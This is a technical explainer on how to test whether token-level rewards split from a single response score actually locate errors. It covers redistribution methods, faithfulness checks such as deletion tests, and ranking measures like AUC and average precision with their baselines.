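# Checking whether token-level rewards point to the errors in a response

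## What a token-level reward is and what it could be right about

A token-level reward is a number that a training procedure gives to one token (a word or a piece of a word) in a language model's response. Reinforcement learning uses these numbers to make some tokens more likely and others less likely. Most training setups start with one score for the whole response, and since 2024 redistribution methods have offered ways to split that score over the tokens. Whether the split falls on the parts of the response that are wrong depends on what a token score is supposed to track, which could be mistakes in the text, the scoring model's reaction to the text, or the token's effect on what the language model writes next.

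### One score for many tokens

The score usually comes from a reward model, a language model whose final layer (the reward head) outputs a single number instead of a next word. Developers train it on human choices between pairs of responses. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the standard Bradley–Terry model puts the probability that people prefer $y^w$ to $y^l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y^w)-r(x,y^l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training raises that probability for the pairs in the data. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, notes that this loss uses only the model's output at the last token. The head can also produce a number at every earlier position, but nothing in training gives those numbers a meaning. For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with a check of the final answer, which gives 1 if the answer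 is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The language model under training, called the policy and written $\pi$, then produces a response $y_1,\dots,y_T$, and a policy-gradient method updates it along

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_t\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

The advantage $A_t$ multiplies token $t$'s gradient, so a positive value makes the token more likely and a negative value makes it less likely. In GRPO, a popular method for reasoning models, every token in a response has the same advantage. To compute it, GRPO samples several responses to one prompt, subtracts their mean score from each response's score, and divides by the standard deviation. PPO, an older method, assigns the reward model's score to the last token and a small penalty to each token for drifting away from a reference model. It also trains a value function, which predicts the expected remaining reward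 from each position, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. PPO uses the differences between successive predictions to compute token-level advantages, so it already does a kind of credit assignment, and the quality of that assignment depends on the value function.

The problem with uniform credit gets worse as responses get longer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts typical responses at about 500 tokens for school-level mathematics and cites an average of about 23,000 for one model on competition problems. With uniform credit, an error at token 40 gets the same penalty as each of the thousands of correct tokens around it. According to *OPPO* (2026), if only $k$ of $T$ tokens are responsible for the outcome, the signal on those tokens shrinks by a factor of $k/T$, while updates to the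 rest contribute nothing on average and add noise. Having people label the bad passages by hand would locate the errors, but it costs much more than splitting an existing score among the tokens.

### How the methods divide the score

Below, $r_t$ is the share of token $t$.

- Attention-based credit (ABC), from Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: $r_t=\alpha_t\,r(x,y)$, where $\alpha_t$ is the attention that the reward model's last layer, averaged over its heads, pays to token $t$ when it computes the score.
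- Incremental scoring, from Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*: $r_t=r(x,y_{\le t})-r(x,y_{\le t-1})$, the change in the reward model's score when the token joins the prefix.
- The log-ratio reward, which Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, analyze: $r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$, which is high for tokens that preference training has made likelier than they were under the reference model.
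- Shapley values, from Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*: $r_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)]$, the average change in the score $v$ when text unit $i$ joins a subset $S$ of the other units, with blanks in place of the missing ones.
- Gradient attribution, from Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*: $I_t=R(E)-R(E_{t\leftarrow\varnothing})\approx\nabla_{e_t}R(E)^{\top}(e_t-e_\varnothing)$, an estimate of how far the score $R$ would fall if a padding token's embedding $e_\varnothing$ replaced the token's own embedding $e_t$ in the sequence $E$.

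A reward model computes a hidden state (an internal vector) at every token and normally applies its reward head only to the last one. RED applies the same head to all of them and takes the difference between consecutive scores as each token's reward, without retraining or changing the model. These rewards add up to $r(x,y)-r(x,\varnothing)$, the full score minus the score of the bare prompt. Zhang's survey wrongly describes RED as training a lightweight linear-regression probe on the hidden states to predict each token's contribution, but the RED paper describes no such probe. This matters for testing the method, because one could check how well a probe fits its training targets, and RED has none. It relies on the head giving sensible scores at earlier tokens, even though the head was trained only on final ones.

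According to Nikulkov, the readings are sensible only if the score of each prefix equals the expected final score over the ways the response might continue, $r(x,y_{\le t})=\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)\mid x,y_{\le t}]$. Each increment is then the change in expected reward that the token brings. There is no particular reason to expect ordinary reward models to satisfy this condition, and in Nikulkov's tests they picked the better of two half-finished responses only 48% to 60% of the time.

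Something similar holds for the log-ratio. Rafailov and colleagues show that for a policy $\pi^*$ that is optimal under the reward and the penalty for drifting,

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}=\rho_t+V^*_{t+1}-V^*_t,$$

where $\rho_t$ is the underlying reward at token $t$ and $V^*_t$ is the optimal value of the prefix before it. If reward arrives only at the end, $\rho_t$ is zero everywhere else, and the log-ratio is just the change in value. But it is the value for an ideal continuation. The policy actually in training may do much worse from the same prefix.

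Removal-based methods score the finished text with pieces missing. Exact Shapley values require a score for every subset of the $N$ units, $2^N$ in all, so Cao and colleagues group tokens into phrases or sentences and approximate the values. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the explanation tools SHAP and LIME, which mask tokens in many combinations and fit a small linear model to the resulting scores. Each token's coefficient is its contribution. Shapley values, SHAP and LIME all require the reward model to score incomplete text, although it was trained on complete responses. The gradient estimate takes one forward and one backward pass over the intact text, but it only approximates how replacing a token would change the score.

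Some methods also ignore whether a token raised or lowered the score. Attention weights can't be negative, so under ABC every token of a badly scored response gets part of the penalty, including the correct ones. The gradient method produces signs, but Wu and colleagues drop them by default because a signed version trained worse. They use the size $|I_t|$ to set how much reward or penalty a token gets on top of its reasoning step's score. In a step with a negative score, a token that strongly *raised* the score therefore gets a heavier penalty than one that had no effect. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) takes gradients from a language model that judges whether a response meets a criterion, and turns them into positive shares of the reward. When the judge answers "False", the reward to share out is zero, so the token rewards don't show where the response went wrong.

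The number used to weight a token's gradient can differ from the token's reward. *Grad2Reward* computes the advantage of token $t$ from the sum of all rewards from $t$ to the end, so an early token's advantage also depends on later rewards. Wu and colleagues add the token's reward to its GRPO advantage. Anyone who tests "the token scores" therefore has to say which of these numbers they mean.

Several of these papers also argue that their split leaves the best possible policy unchanged. Any split, even a random one, has that property if it preserves the total reward of every response, so the property can't be used to tell good splits from bad ones.

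### Three targets

Zhang warns against treating predictive value, plausibility and causal contribution as one unspecified quantity called "credit". Token rewards have three targets that should be kept separate.

Token scores are faithful to the reward model if they correctly predict how its score changes when the text changes, whether or not the reward model itself is right. The term comes from research on explaining model predictions. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning) from plausibility (how convincing people find it), and notes that an explanation can have either one without the other.

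Error localization means that the tokens or steps that are wrong get the worst scores. Errors are judged from the text, normally by a careful annotator, and not from the reward model's output.

Outcome credit is the change in expected final reward from choosing one token instead of another at the same point:

$$\Delta_t=\mathbb{E}[R\mid x,y_{<t},\,y_t=a]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid x,y_{<t},\,y_t=a'].$$

An advantage compares $a$ with the policy's average choice at that point instead of with a particular alternative $a'$. The expectation averages over everything the policy might write afterwards, so the same token in the same text can have different outcome credit under two policies, whereas an error mark does not depend on the policy.

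A small example shows how the three differ. Someone asks when a train will arrive if it leaves at 3 pm and travels 120 km at 60 km/h. The model answers, "The trip takes 3 hours, so it arrives at 6 pm." The trip actually takes 2 hours, so the right answer is 5 pm.

An annotator marks "3 hours". The rest follows correctly from it, since three hours after 3 pm is indeed 6 pm. (An annotator with instructions to mark every false statement would mark "6 pm" as well, so even this target depends on a convention.)

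Suppose the reward model reacts only to the final answer, giving −2 to any response that ends in "6 pm" and +2 to any that ends in "5 pm". Changing "3 hours" to "2 hours" while leaving "6 pm" in place doesn't change the score. Changing "6 pm" to "5 pm" raises it by 4, even with the bad step still there. With the corrected text as the baseline, the Shapley values over the four combinations are 0 for "3 hours" and −4 for "6 pm". These values describe the reward model accurately, but they miss the error the annotator marked. Such a reward model is plausible. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that four of the process reward models it examined, which are meant to judge each step of a solution, gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of responses. The final step typically contains the answer.

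The outcome credit a phrase receives depends on the policy that completes the response. Suppose the policy reaches the right answer 90% of the time after "The trip takes". Once it has written "3 hours", the figure drops to 10%, because it only occasionally checks its work, and after "6 pm" the figure is 0%. Then "3 hours" has a credit of −0.8 and "6 pm" only −0.1. But a different policy might tend to state the correct answer, 5 pm, regardless of its working. For that policy the figures could be 90%, 80% and 0%, which would put nearly all the blame on "6 pm", even though correcting either phrase can repair the final answer. Real models sometimes behave like the second policy. When Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had people check solutions with correct answers, a substantial share contained wrong steps, and the share was larger on harder problems.

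Error marks and outcome credit also differ in real wrong solutions. *Critical Tokens Matter* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2024) found that the token where the chance of success collapsed differed from the human-marked error in 65% of cases on one mathematics dataset and 87% on another. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows a solution with two sharp drops in the chance of success, neither on the miscalculation.

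### Which test measures which target

| Test | What the tester compares with the token scores | Target | Where the blame should fall in the train example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit and rescore | The change in the reward model's score after an edit | Faithfulness | "6 pm" |
| Human error marks | Error spans, the stretches that annotators mark as wrong | Error localization | "3 hours" |
| First wrong step | The first step that an annotator rejects | Error localization, by step | The clause with "3 hours" |
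| Planted errors | The place where the tester inserted a mistake | Error localization | "3 hours", if the tester plants it in a correct answer and leaves "5 pm" alone |
| Replay | Success rates of new continuations with and without the token | Outcome credit | Either phrase, depending on the policy |

Replay means cutting a response at some token, feeding the part before the cut back to the model, and sampling new endings. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) calls it the standard way to investigate which tokens caused success or failure.

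A method can pass one of these tests and fail another even when its arithmetic is correct. In the train example, a split that marks "3 hours" as the error agrees with the annotator but misdescribes the reward model. Replay would support that split for the first policy and contradict it for the second. In the planted-error test, the reward model's score stays at +2 with "5 pm" left in place, so no method that describes the reward model accurately could find the mistake.

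Token-level rewards can match human marks poorly for two different reasons. The error may not have affected the reward model's score, in which case a better way of splitting that score won't help. Or the error may have affected the score, but the split assigned that effect to other tokens. To tell these apart, a tester has to correct the marked passage, score the response again, and see whether the score changes.

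## Checking first that the token scores reflect the reward model

Before paying annotators to mark errors, a tester can check whether the token scores reflect the reward model at all. If they don't, the tester can learn little about which errors the reward model detected by comparing the scores with human marks. The checks below need no error labels. The fastest use numbers that training already computes, and the slowest takes about half an hour of GPU time for one pair of responses.

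### How concentrated the credit is, and where it lands

The cheapest check looks at how evenly a method spreads credit within a response. Take the size of each token's score and divide by the total, so that the weights $w_t$ add up to 1. The Gini coefficient of these weights is 0 when all tokens get the same share and close to 1 when a few tokens get nearly everything. The effective-token ratio,

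$$\frac{1}{T\sum_t w_t^2},$$

is 1 for equal weights and $k/T$ when $k$ tokens share all the credit equally.

Lafuente-Mercado (2026), in *ARCA*, logged both numbers while training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the model and trains a small add-on. LoRA keeps the model so close to its reference model that log-ratios are tiny, and scaling them to add up to 1 can distort the weights in two ways. Implementations add a small constant to every score to avoid dividing by zero. If the scores are much smaller than that constant, all the weights come out nearly equal. If the constant is negligible, meaningless differences between scores can give a few tokens almost all the credit. In the experiment, weights based on the size of the log-ratio had a Gini coefficient of 0.94 and an effective-token ratio of 0.055, equivalent to about 28 tokens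 in a 500-token response.

Nearly equal weights are a clear failure, because the method then gives uniform credit, whatever its formula, and any training gain must come from something else. High concentration is harder to interpret, because blame should be concentrated in a response with one wrong number, and neither measure shows whether the credit is on the right tokens. Lafuente-Mercado proposes weighting each token by how far the add-on moves its hidden state. This gave a moderate ratio of 0.33, but the calculation doesn't use the response's reward, so a moderate ratio isn't evidence of correct credit either. In this small test (one training run per method, 200 test problems), the model trained with uniform credit solved 62% of the problems, compared with 59% for the new weights and 56.5% for the log-ratio weights.

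Another easy check is to count which kinds of token get the most credit. Credit on whitespace and punctuation looks like an obvious mistake, since a line break can't be false. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) cites an earlier finding that the log-ratio reward gives too much importance to punctuation and line breaks.

But Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* that these positions can matter to a model. They asked two language models whether a story's author was in the wrong, with and without a hint from the user that the author was, and traced where in the text the hint had its influence. In one model, Gemma-4-E4B-it, 29.5% of the four-space indents were among the top 5% of tokens by this influence. To check this, they ran the model on one version of the prompt and replaced its internal activations at whitespace positions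 in the response with those from the other version. This closed 11.4% of the gap between the two sets of next-token predictions. Across the groups of positions they tried, copying activations had about 2.3 to 8.1 times the effect of copying them at the same number of random positions.

The model had apparently stored information about the hint at the indents, and a reward model could do something similar because it has the same kind of architecture. For training, though, the token itself matters, because the policy controls whether there is a line break but not what the reward model stores there. When whitespace gets heavy credit, it is therefore worth replacing those tokens and scoring the response again, since the credit is misplaced if the score barely changes.

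### Whether the scores hold still

The next check requires scoring each response once with each of several saved checkpoints (copies of a model from different stages of training). Zhao and colleagues did this for the log-ratio reward. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 2,000 samples with DPO, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, and followed 200 samples over 15 checkpoints. As training went on, the ranking of tokens by the size of their log-ratio correlated more closely with the final ranking, but only 56% of the top tokens were the same early and late in training.

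In a separate run, the token weights that the paper's own method learns from the log-ratio started with a rank correlation of 0.493 with those at the final checkpoint. The early and final top 20% of tokens overlapped by 33.6%, which is weak agreement because two unrelated rankings would overlap by about 20%. The rise in correlation is also less informative than it looks, because the correlation must reach 1 when the final checkpoint is compared with itself.

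Log-ratio scores have to change as the model learns, because it starts out identical to its reference, with every log-ratio at zero. Instability therefore doesn't make the scores unfaithful, but early scores can't stand in for late ones, and anyone who reports how well log-ratios match errors has to say which checkpoint they used. Scores are also less reliable for some tokens than for others. Zhao and colleagues found that a token's score varied more over the second half of training where the reference model had been less certain of the next token, with a rank correlation of 0.86.

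Attention-based credit (ABC), incremental scoring and gradient attribution usually use a frozen reward model, which gives the same text the same scores every time, so the useful comparison is between separately trained reward models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which equally accurate models gave contradictory attributions for the same input, though each set of scores may still be faithful to its own model. Stable scores can also be wrong, as when a rule always gives the last token all the credit.

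### The deletion test

The deletion test asks directly whether the highest-scored tokens matter to the reward model. Let $S$ be a set of tokens and $y_{S\leftarrow\varnothing}$ the response with something neutral in their place. The drop in score is

$$D(S)=r(x,y)-r(x,y_{S\leftarrow\varnothing}).$$

1. Score the intact response.
2. Rank its tokens by their token scores and replace the top $k$, say 5% of the response.
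3. Score the edited response and calculate the drop.
4. Do the same with $k$ random tokens, many times over, to see how much damage any replacement does.
5. Replace the $k$ tokens with the worst scores. If the method gives signs, the reward model's score should now go *up*.

If the scores are faithful, the drop in step 3 is clearly larger than the random drops. Step 5 matters most for finding errors, but a method that reports only the sizes of scores gives no prediction for that step.

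Replacing tokens one at a time takes 501 scoring passes for a 500-token response. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which tests explanations of vision-language models, sorts the tokens by attribution, divides them into at most 20 groups and replaces one group after another, so it needs at most 21 passes. Replacing groups also helps when a response repeats itself. If it gives the wrong arrival time twice, replacing either mention alone may not change the score, while replacing both changes it a lot.

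*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) adds the reverse test of blanking out everything except the top-scoring tokens and checking whether the output stays the same. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) compares removing the most influential tokens first with removing the least influential first, up to 20% of the text.

Methods must also be compared at equal amounts of removal. Some tests keep or blank out each token at random, with a probability set by its score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports that a method can do better on these tests just because its scores are higher on average, which changes how much text remains. The paper corrects for this by raising every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average probability is the same for all methods. Fixing $k$ in the simple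 test above also keeps the amount removed equal, but a rule such as "remove every token scored above 0.5" lets it vary between methods again.

If the top tokens do no better than random ones, the scores don't describe the reward model. They may still match human error marks, but for some other reason, such as a tendency to pick out numbers.

### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues give two conditions for calling an attribution faithful, and both are relative to a stated kind of edit. Their definition concerns a language model's output, but it carries over to a reward score. Agreement means that the token scores predict the effect of the edit to within a tolerance $\xi$:

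$$|\Delta r-\widehat{\Delta r}|\le\xi,$$

where $\Delta r$ is the measured change and $\widehat{\Delta r}$ is the change that the token scores imply. Validity means that the model's training covered inputs like the edited one.

Agreement is stricter than the deletion test, which only requires the ranking to be roughly right. ABC can't meet it in general, and its shares can at best rank tokens correctly. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves the reward model's preferences unchanged. It also leaves every $D(S)$ unchanged. But it changes every ABC share, and if a response originally scored −2, all its shares change sign.

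Incremental scoring gives each token the change in reward from adding it to the response so far, so the scores exactly match the effect of cutting the response off one token earlier. But their validity is doubtful, because ordinary reward models judge unfinished responses poorly. The scores also aren't guaranteed to match how the reward changes when a token inside a finished response is replaced.

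Gradient attribution estimates how much replacing a token would change the reward, so a tester can replace a sample of tokens and compare each estimate with the measured change. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes. Madsen and colleagues note that it predicts the effect of a full replacement only if the model behaves almost linearly over that distance.

Validity is the harder condition for the deletion test to meet. Replacing a token with a zero vector, a random token or an arbitrary mask produces input unlike what the model was trained on. The change in score may then reflect how the model handles unfamiliar input rather than what the missing token contributed. Madsen and colleagues avoid this by training their language model with masked tokens so that it learns to handle them, but ordinary reward models aren't trained this way.

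The choice of replacement can matter a great deal. Wu and colleagues trained a policy four times, changing only what their gradient method used to represent an absent token. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 53.8% with a padding token, 52.5% with the mean of all token embeddings, 51.4% with a zero vector and 50.3% with the marker that ends a turn. Giving every token its step's score, without splitting that score within the step, reached 50.6%, so using the end-of-turn marker removed the benefit of splitting. They attribute this to the marker signalling a finished response, which is something the reward model judges. They preferred the padding token because it almost never occurs inside a response, but the reward model has therefore hardly ever scored a response containing one, so its validity as a replacement is also questionable.

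Some evidence suggests that missing words have little effect on reward models. In *reWordBench* (2025), deleting words lowered ten reward models' accuracy at ranking pairs of responses by at most about 0.04. But the deletion test depends on individual scores, which can change even when ranking accuracy stays about the same.

The comparison with random tokens removes part of the problem, since replacing random tokens also makes the text unnatural. It works best if the random tokens are similar in kind and position to the tokens being tested, because replacing a number with padding may do more damage than replacing a comma. Repeating the test with several replacements also helps. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* hides tokens by blocking attention to them, which at least leaves the other tokens in their original positions. A natural edit, such as changing "6 pm" to "5 pm", is the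 safest, but it measures the effect of that change rather than the effect of removing the token.

### Interventions inside the reward model

The most demanding check changes the reward model's internal computation. Nadaf (2026) applied it to the reward models Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM using *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models. Each model has 32 layers, and every layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block that add their outputs to a running total. The reward head takes a weighted sum of the final total, so the score splits exactly into contributions from the 64 blocks, the initial embedding and a constant. Nadaf then swapped each block's output between a preferred and a rejected response and measured how much the score changed.

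The contributions did not predict the effects of the swaps. The rank correlation between the sizes of the contributions and the sizes of the effects averaged −0.256 for Skywork-Reward and −0.027 for ArmoRM. For one pair of responses in Skywork-Reward, the last feed-forward block made the largest contribution, 5.60, but swapping it had almost no effect, while swapping the first feed-forward block moved the score by 30.31. Nadaf's explanation is that other parts of the network can compensate for a late block, but all later parts depend on the early blocks.

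This comparison was of blocks rather than tokens, and it used only one pair of responses per model for each of three qualities (helpfulness, correctness and safety). Some of the swaps may also have been invalid, because putting one response's activations into another creates a mixture that the later layers were not trained on. Still, the comparison shows that a split can add up exactly to the score yet fail to predict the effect of an intervention. RED's increments and exact Shapley values also have fixed totals, but that alone is not evidence that they are faithful.

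The result isn't universal. In the experiment with the hint, Im and colleagues found median rank correlations of 0.58 and 0.68 between their attributions and the effects of removing the corresponding changes. Researchers have to measure whether attributions predict the effects of interventions for each method and model, which takes time. On one A100 GPU, Nadaf's library needed about 10 seconds per pair to compute the contributions and about 30 minutes to make all the swaps.

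### Faithful to a mistaken score

Token scores can pass all of these checks and still miss the error. For the reward model in the train example, scores that put all the blame on "6 pm" and none on "3 hours" would pass the deletion test.

In another test, Wu and colleagues kept their splitting method the same and changed only the process reward model. Average accuracy was 53.8% with the best of three models and 50.0% with the worst, compared with 48.0% for training on final answers alone. Switching from the best reward model to the worst therefore removed 3.8 points of the method's 5.8-point gain.

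## Scoring the agreement between token rewards and known errors

Measuring error localization requires responses with the wrong tokens already marked and a rule for comparing the marks with the token scores. Several rules are common, and the same scores can look excellent under one and poor under another. Below, $s_t$ is the penalty on token $t$, so a higher $s_t$ means a worse score.

### Five measures and one example

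*Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction* (Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras, 2021) uses the first four measures below to test whether explanations of a translation's quality score point to the mistranslated words. Checking token rewards is a similar task because it also starts from one score for a whole text.

- Area under the ROC curve (AUC): the probability that a randomly chosen wrong token has a higher penalty than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half.
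- Average precision: go down the ranking from the heaviest penalty and, at each wrong token, note what fraction of the tokens so far are wrong. Average precision is the mean of these fractions.
- Recall at K: the fraction of all wrong tokens that are among the K heaviest penalties. K is usually the number of wrong tokens.
- Hit@1: 1 if the heaviest penalty falls on a wrong token and 0 if it doesn't.
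- Credit share: the penalties on wrong tokens divided by the penalties on all tokens. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) defines the same ratio for images.

Suppose a response has 20 tokens, 2 of them wrong, and a method ranks the wrong ones 2nd and 5th. There are 2 × 18 = 36 pairs of a wrong and a correct token. The wrong token in 2nd place outranks 17 correct tokens and the one in 5th place outranks 15, so AUC is 32/36, or 0.89. One of the top two tokens is wrong, and two of the top five are, so average precision is (1/2 + 2/5)/2 = 0.45. The top two include one of the two errors, so recall at 2 is 0.5. The top token is correct, so hit@1 is 0.

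The credit share also depends on the sizes of the penalties. Suppose the five heaviest account for 22%, 16%, 13%, 11% and 8% of the total, and the other 15 tokens account for 2% each. The wrong tokens then get 16% + 8% = 24%, and the correct tokens get the other 76%.

| Measure | Question it answers | Example | Random ranking, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | Does a wrong token usually rank above a correct one? | 0.89 | 0.50 |
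| Average precision | Are there many false alarms above the errors? | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Recall at 2 | How many errors are among the two heaviest penalties? | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Hit@1 | Is the heaviest penalty on an error? | 0 | 0.10 |
| Credit share | How much of the penalty falls on errors? | 0.24 | 0.10 |

With this ranking, the credit share can't exceed one half, because each wrong token has a different correct token directly above it. But it can be almost zero. If the top token received 99% of the penalty, the wrong tokens together would receive less than 1%, and the other four measures would stay the same.

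### Why a high AUC can mislead

When errors are rare, AUC can be high even if the heaviest penalties all fall on correct tokens. For example, a 500-token response might have 10 wrong tokens and 30 correct tokens that are penalized more heavily than any of the wrong ones. AUC is still 0.94, because those 30 are only 6% of the 490 correct tokens, but average precision is 0.15 and recall at 10 is zero. The 2% error rate in this example is close to the median of 1.87% that *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports for answers to financial questions.

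Real detectors show the same gap between AUC and average precision. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta et al., 2026) tested several methods for finding hallucinated tokens, meaning text that the source documents don't support. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people marked the unsupported passages, one method had an AUC of 0.89 but an average precision of 0.39. Of two weaker methods, the one with the higher AUC (0.61 against 0.54) had the lower average precision (0.08 against 0.27).

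Average precision is not always better than AUC when errors are rare. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two measures differ in which mistakes they weight most. Swapping a wrong token with the correct token just above it raises AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises average precision more when the swap is near the top. Average precision therefore suits methods that put most of the credit on a few tokens. When a method spreads credit widely, tokens in the middle of the ranking also receive much of the penalty, and the credit share is more informative than either measure.

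### Size and sign

Ranking measures ignore the size and sign of the advantages, but a policy update depends on both, so a perfect ranking can still misplace a lot of credit. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, multiply each token's advantage by

$$w_t=(1-\beta)+\beta\,\frac{q_t}{\bar q},$$

where $q_t$ is the token's estimated relevance to the reward, $\bar q$ is the average relevance in the response, and $\beta$ sets how much of the credit follows relevance. The weights average 1, so the response keeps its total credit and only the placement changes. But every token keeps a weight of at least $1-\beta$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and all the relevance falls on the two wrong tokens in the 20-token response. AUC is then 1, while the 18 correct tokens still get 18 × 0.5 = 9 of the 20 units of penalty, or 45%.

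The sign of a token's advantage can also be wrong. Zhai and colleagues show a database query whose only mistake is the column it selects. Other rewards outweigh the penalty for the mistake, so when every token gets equal credit, the whole query gets a positive advantage and training makes the wrong column more likely. A method that gave the column the smallest positive advantage would have an AUC of 1 but still reinforce the error. The fraction of wrong tokens that get a positive advantage is therefore also worth reporting.

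When scores have both signs, positive and negative values cancel in the total and the simple credit share breaks down. One remedy is to count only the penalties:

$$\frac{\sum_{t\in E}\max(-A_t,0)}{\sum_{t}\max(-A_t,0)},$$

where $E$ is the set of wrong tokens. The tester should settle on a conversion in advance. The CLEVR-XAI paper tried ten ways of turning raw scores into one positive number per pixel and reported the best one for each method and measure, which makes every method look better than it would with a fixed rule.

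Penalties on correct tokens may also do more damage than missed errors. In the BALTO experiments, Li and colleagues trained a model with token penalties from an automatic checker and then corrupted the checker's labels. The share of responses without unsupported claims fell from 92.5% to 87.5% when 20% of the wrong tokens went unpenalized, and to 76.5% when 20% of the correct factual tokens were penalized. Correct tokens are much more common, though, so the second change probably corrupted many more labels.

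### Baselines

Every report of agreement needs to include, for the same responses, the agreement obtained by ranking tokens at random, by position in the response, and by rarity under the policy, as well as the agreement between human annotators.

A random ranking has an average AUC of 0.5, and its average recall at K and hit@1 equal the fraction of tokens that are wrong (with K set to the number of wrong tokens). Its average precision is higher than that fraction in short texts. With $k$ wrong tokens out of $n$, it averages

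$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[H_n+\frac{k-1}{n-1}\,(n-H_n)\Big],\qquad H_n=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n,$$

which gives the 0.22 in the table. The correction matters in practice. In the Romanian–English translations that Fomicheva and colleagues used, 28% of the words were wrong and random scores had an average precision of 0.38. In the Nepali–English ones, 65% were wrong and random scores reached 0.70. A gradient method scored 0.65 on the first set and 0.81 on the second, so its lower score was further above chance.

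Token position matters because errors aren't spread evenly. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that hallucinations concentrate towards the end of long summaries. On such data, a rule that simply penalizes later tokens more would beat a random ranking.

The rarity baseline penalizes each token by $-\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, which is high for tokens to which the policy gave low probability. On the Romanian translations, the translation model's own log-probabilities had an AUC of 0.73, the same as the gradient method. On the Estonian ones, their AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.64 for the gradient method. The same kind of baseline had an AUC of only 0.47 on RAGTruth, but Furumai and colleagues computed the probabilities with a separate model rather than the one that wrote each answer. The rarity baseline is especially important for the log-ratio reward, which contains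 the policy's log-probability. If the log-ratio finds errors no better than rarity alone, the comparison with the reference model isn't helping to find them.

Agreement between human annotators gives a practical ceiling for the scores. To estimate it, the tester scores one annotator's marks against the others' with the same measures. People often disagree about which words are wrong. *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2021) reports a kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, between 0.45 and 0.67 for translated words. A method can exceed the ceiling if the majority's marks are taken as the truth, as they were in that task, because it can match the majority more closely than a single annotator does.

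### Turning marks into token labels

Annotators mark characters or words, but training changes the probabilities of tokens. These rules avoid most alignment errors:

1. Save the character positions of each mark. A quoted error such as "3" may occur several times in a response, and a text search can find the wrong one.
2. Map the positions onto the tokens that the policy actually sampled. Encoding the finished text again can split it differently. Li and colleagues check for this and, if the tokens differ, decode the original sequence one prefix at a time to see which characters each token added.
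3. Label a token as wrong if it overlaps any marked character.
4. If the scores belong to smaller pieces than the labels, combine them by a fixed rule. Fomicheva and colleagues gave each word the highest score among its pieces. That works for rankings, but for the credit share the tester should add up the pieces, since taking the maximum discards part of the penalty.

The next choice is whether to score the whole error span or only its first token. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, used simple uncertainty measures to detect hallucinated tokens in RAGTruth. The best measure had an AUC near 0.8 for the first token of a span but only slightly above 0.5 for later tokens. The median span was six to eight tokens long, so a single AUC for all hallucinated tokens would mostly reflect the later ones.

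Later tokens in an error span may not be mistakes. In the train example, "3" is wrong, but "hours" is the right unit. In BALTO, penalizing the whole unsupported claim instead of just the wrong words lowered the share of responses without unsupported claims from 92.5% to 82.4%. It makes sense to report scores for both whole spans and first tokens only, and to leave the rest of each span out of the first-token calculation instead of counting it as correct.

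Broad labels also raise the average precision expected by chance. When Furumai and colleagues labelled every token of a hallucinated sentence as wrong, the near-random rarity baseline had an average precision of about 0.26, compared with 0.05 on the passages people had marked in RAGTruth.

Counting tokens gives long spans more weight than short ones, so a tester should also count how many spans the method finds. The usual rule counts a span as found if its overlap with a predicted span exceeds a threshold. Overlap is the number of tokens the two spans share divided by the number in at least one of them. Token and span scores can differ widely. In *DAMASHA* (Teja, Krishna and colleagues, 2025), a model for separating AI-written from human-written passages labelled 98% of tokens correctly but found only 46% of the AI-written passages, even with an overlap threshold of 0.3.

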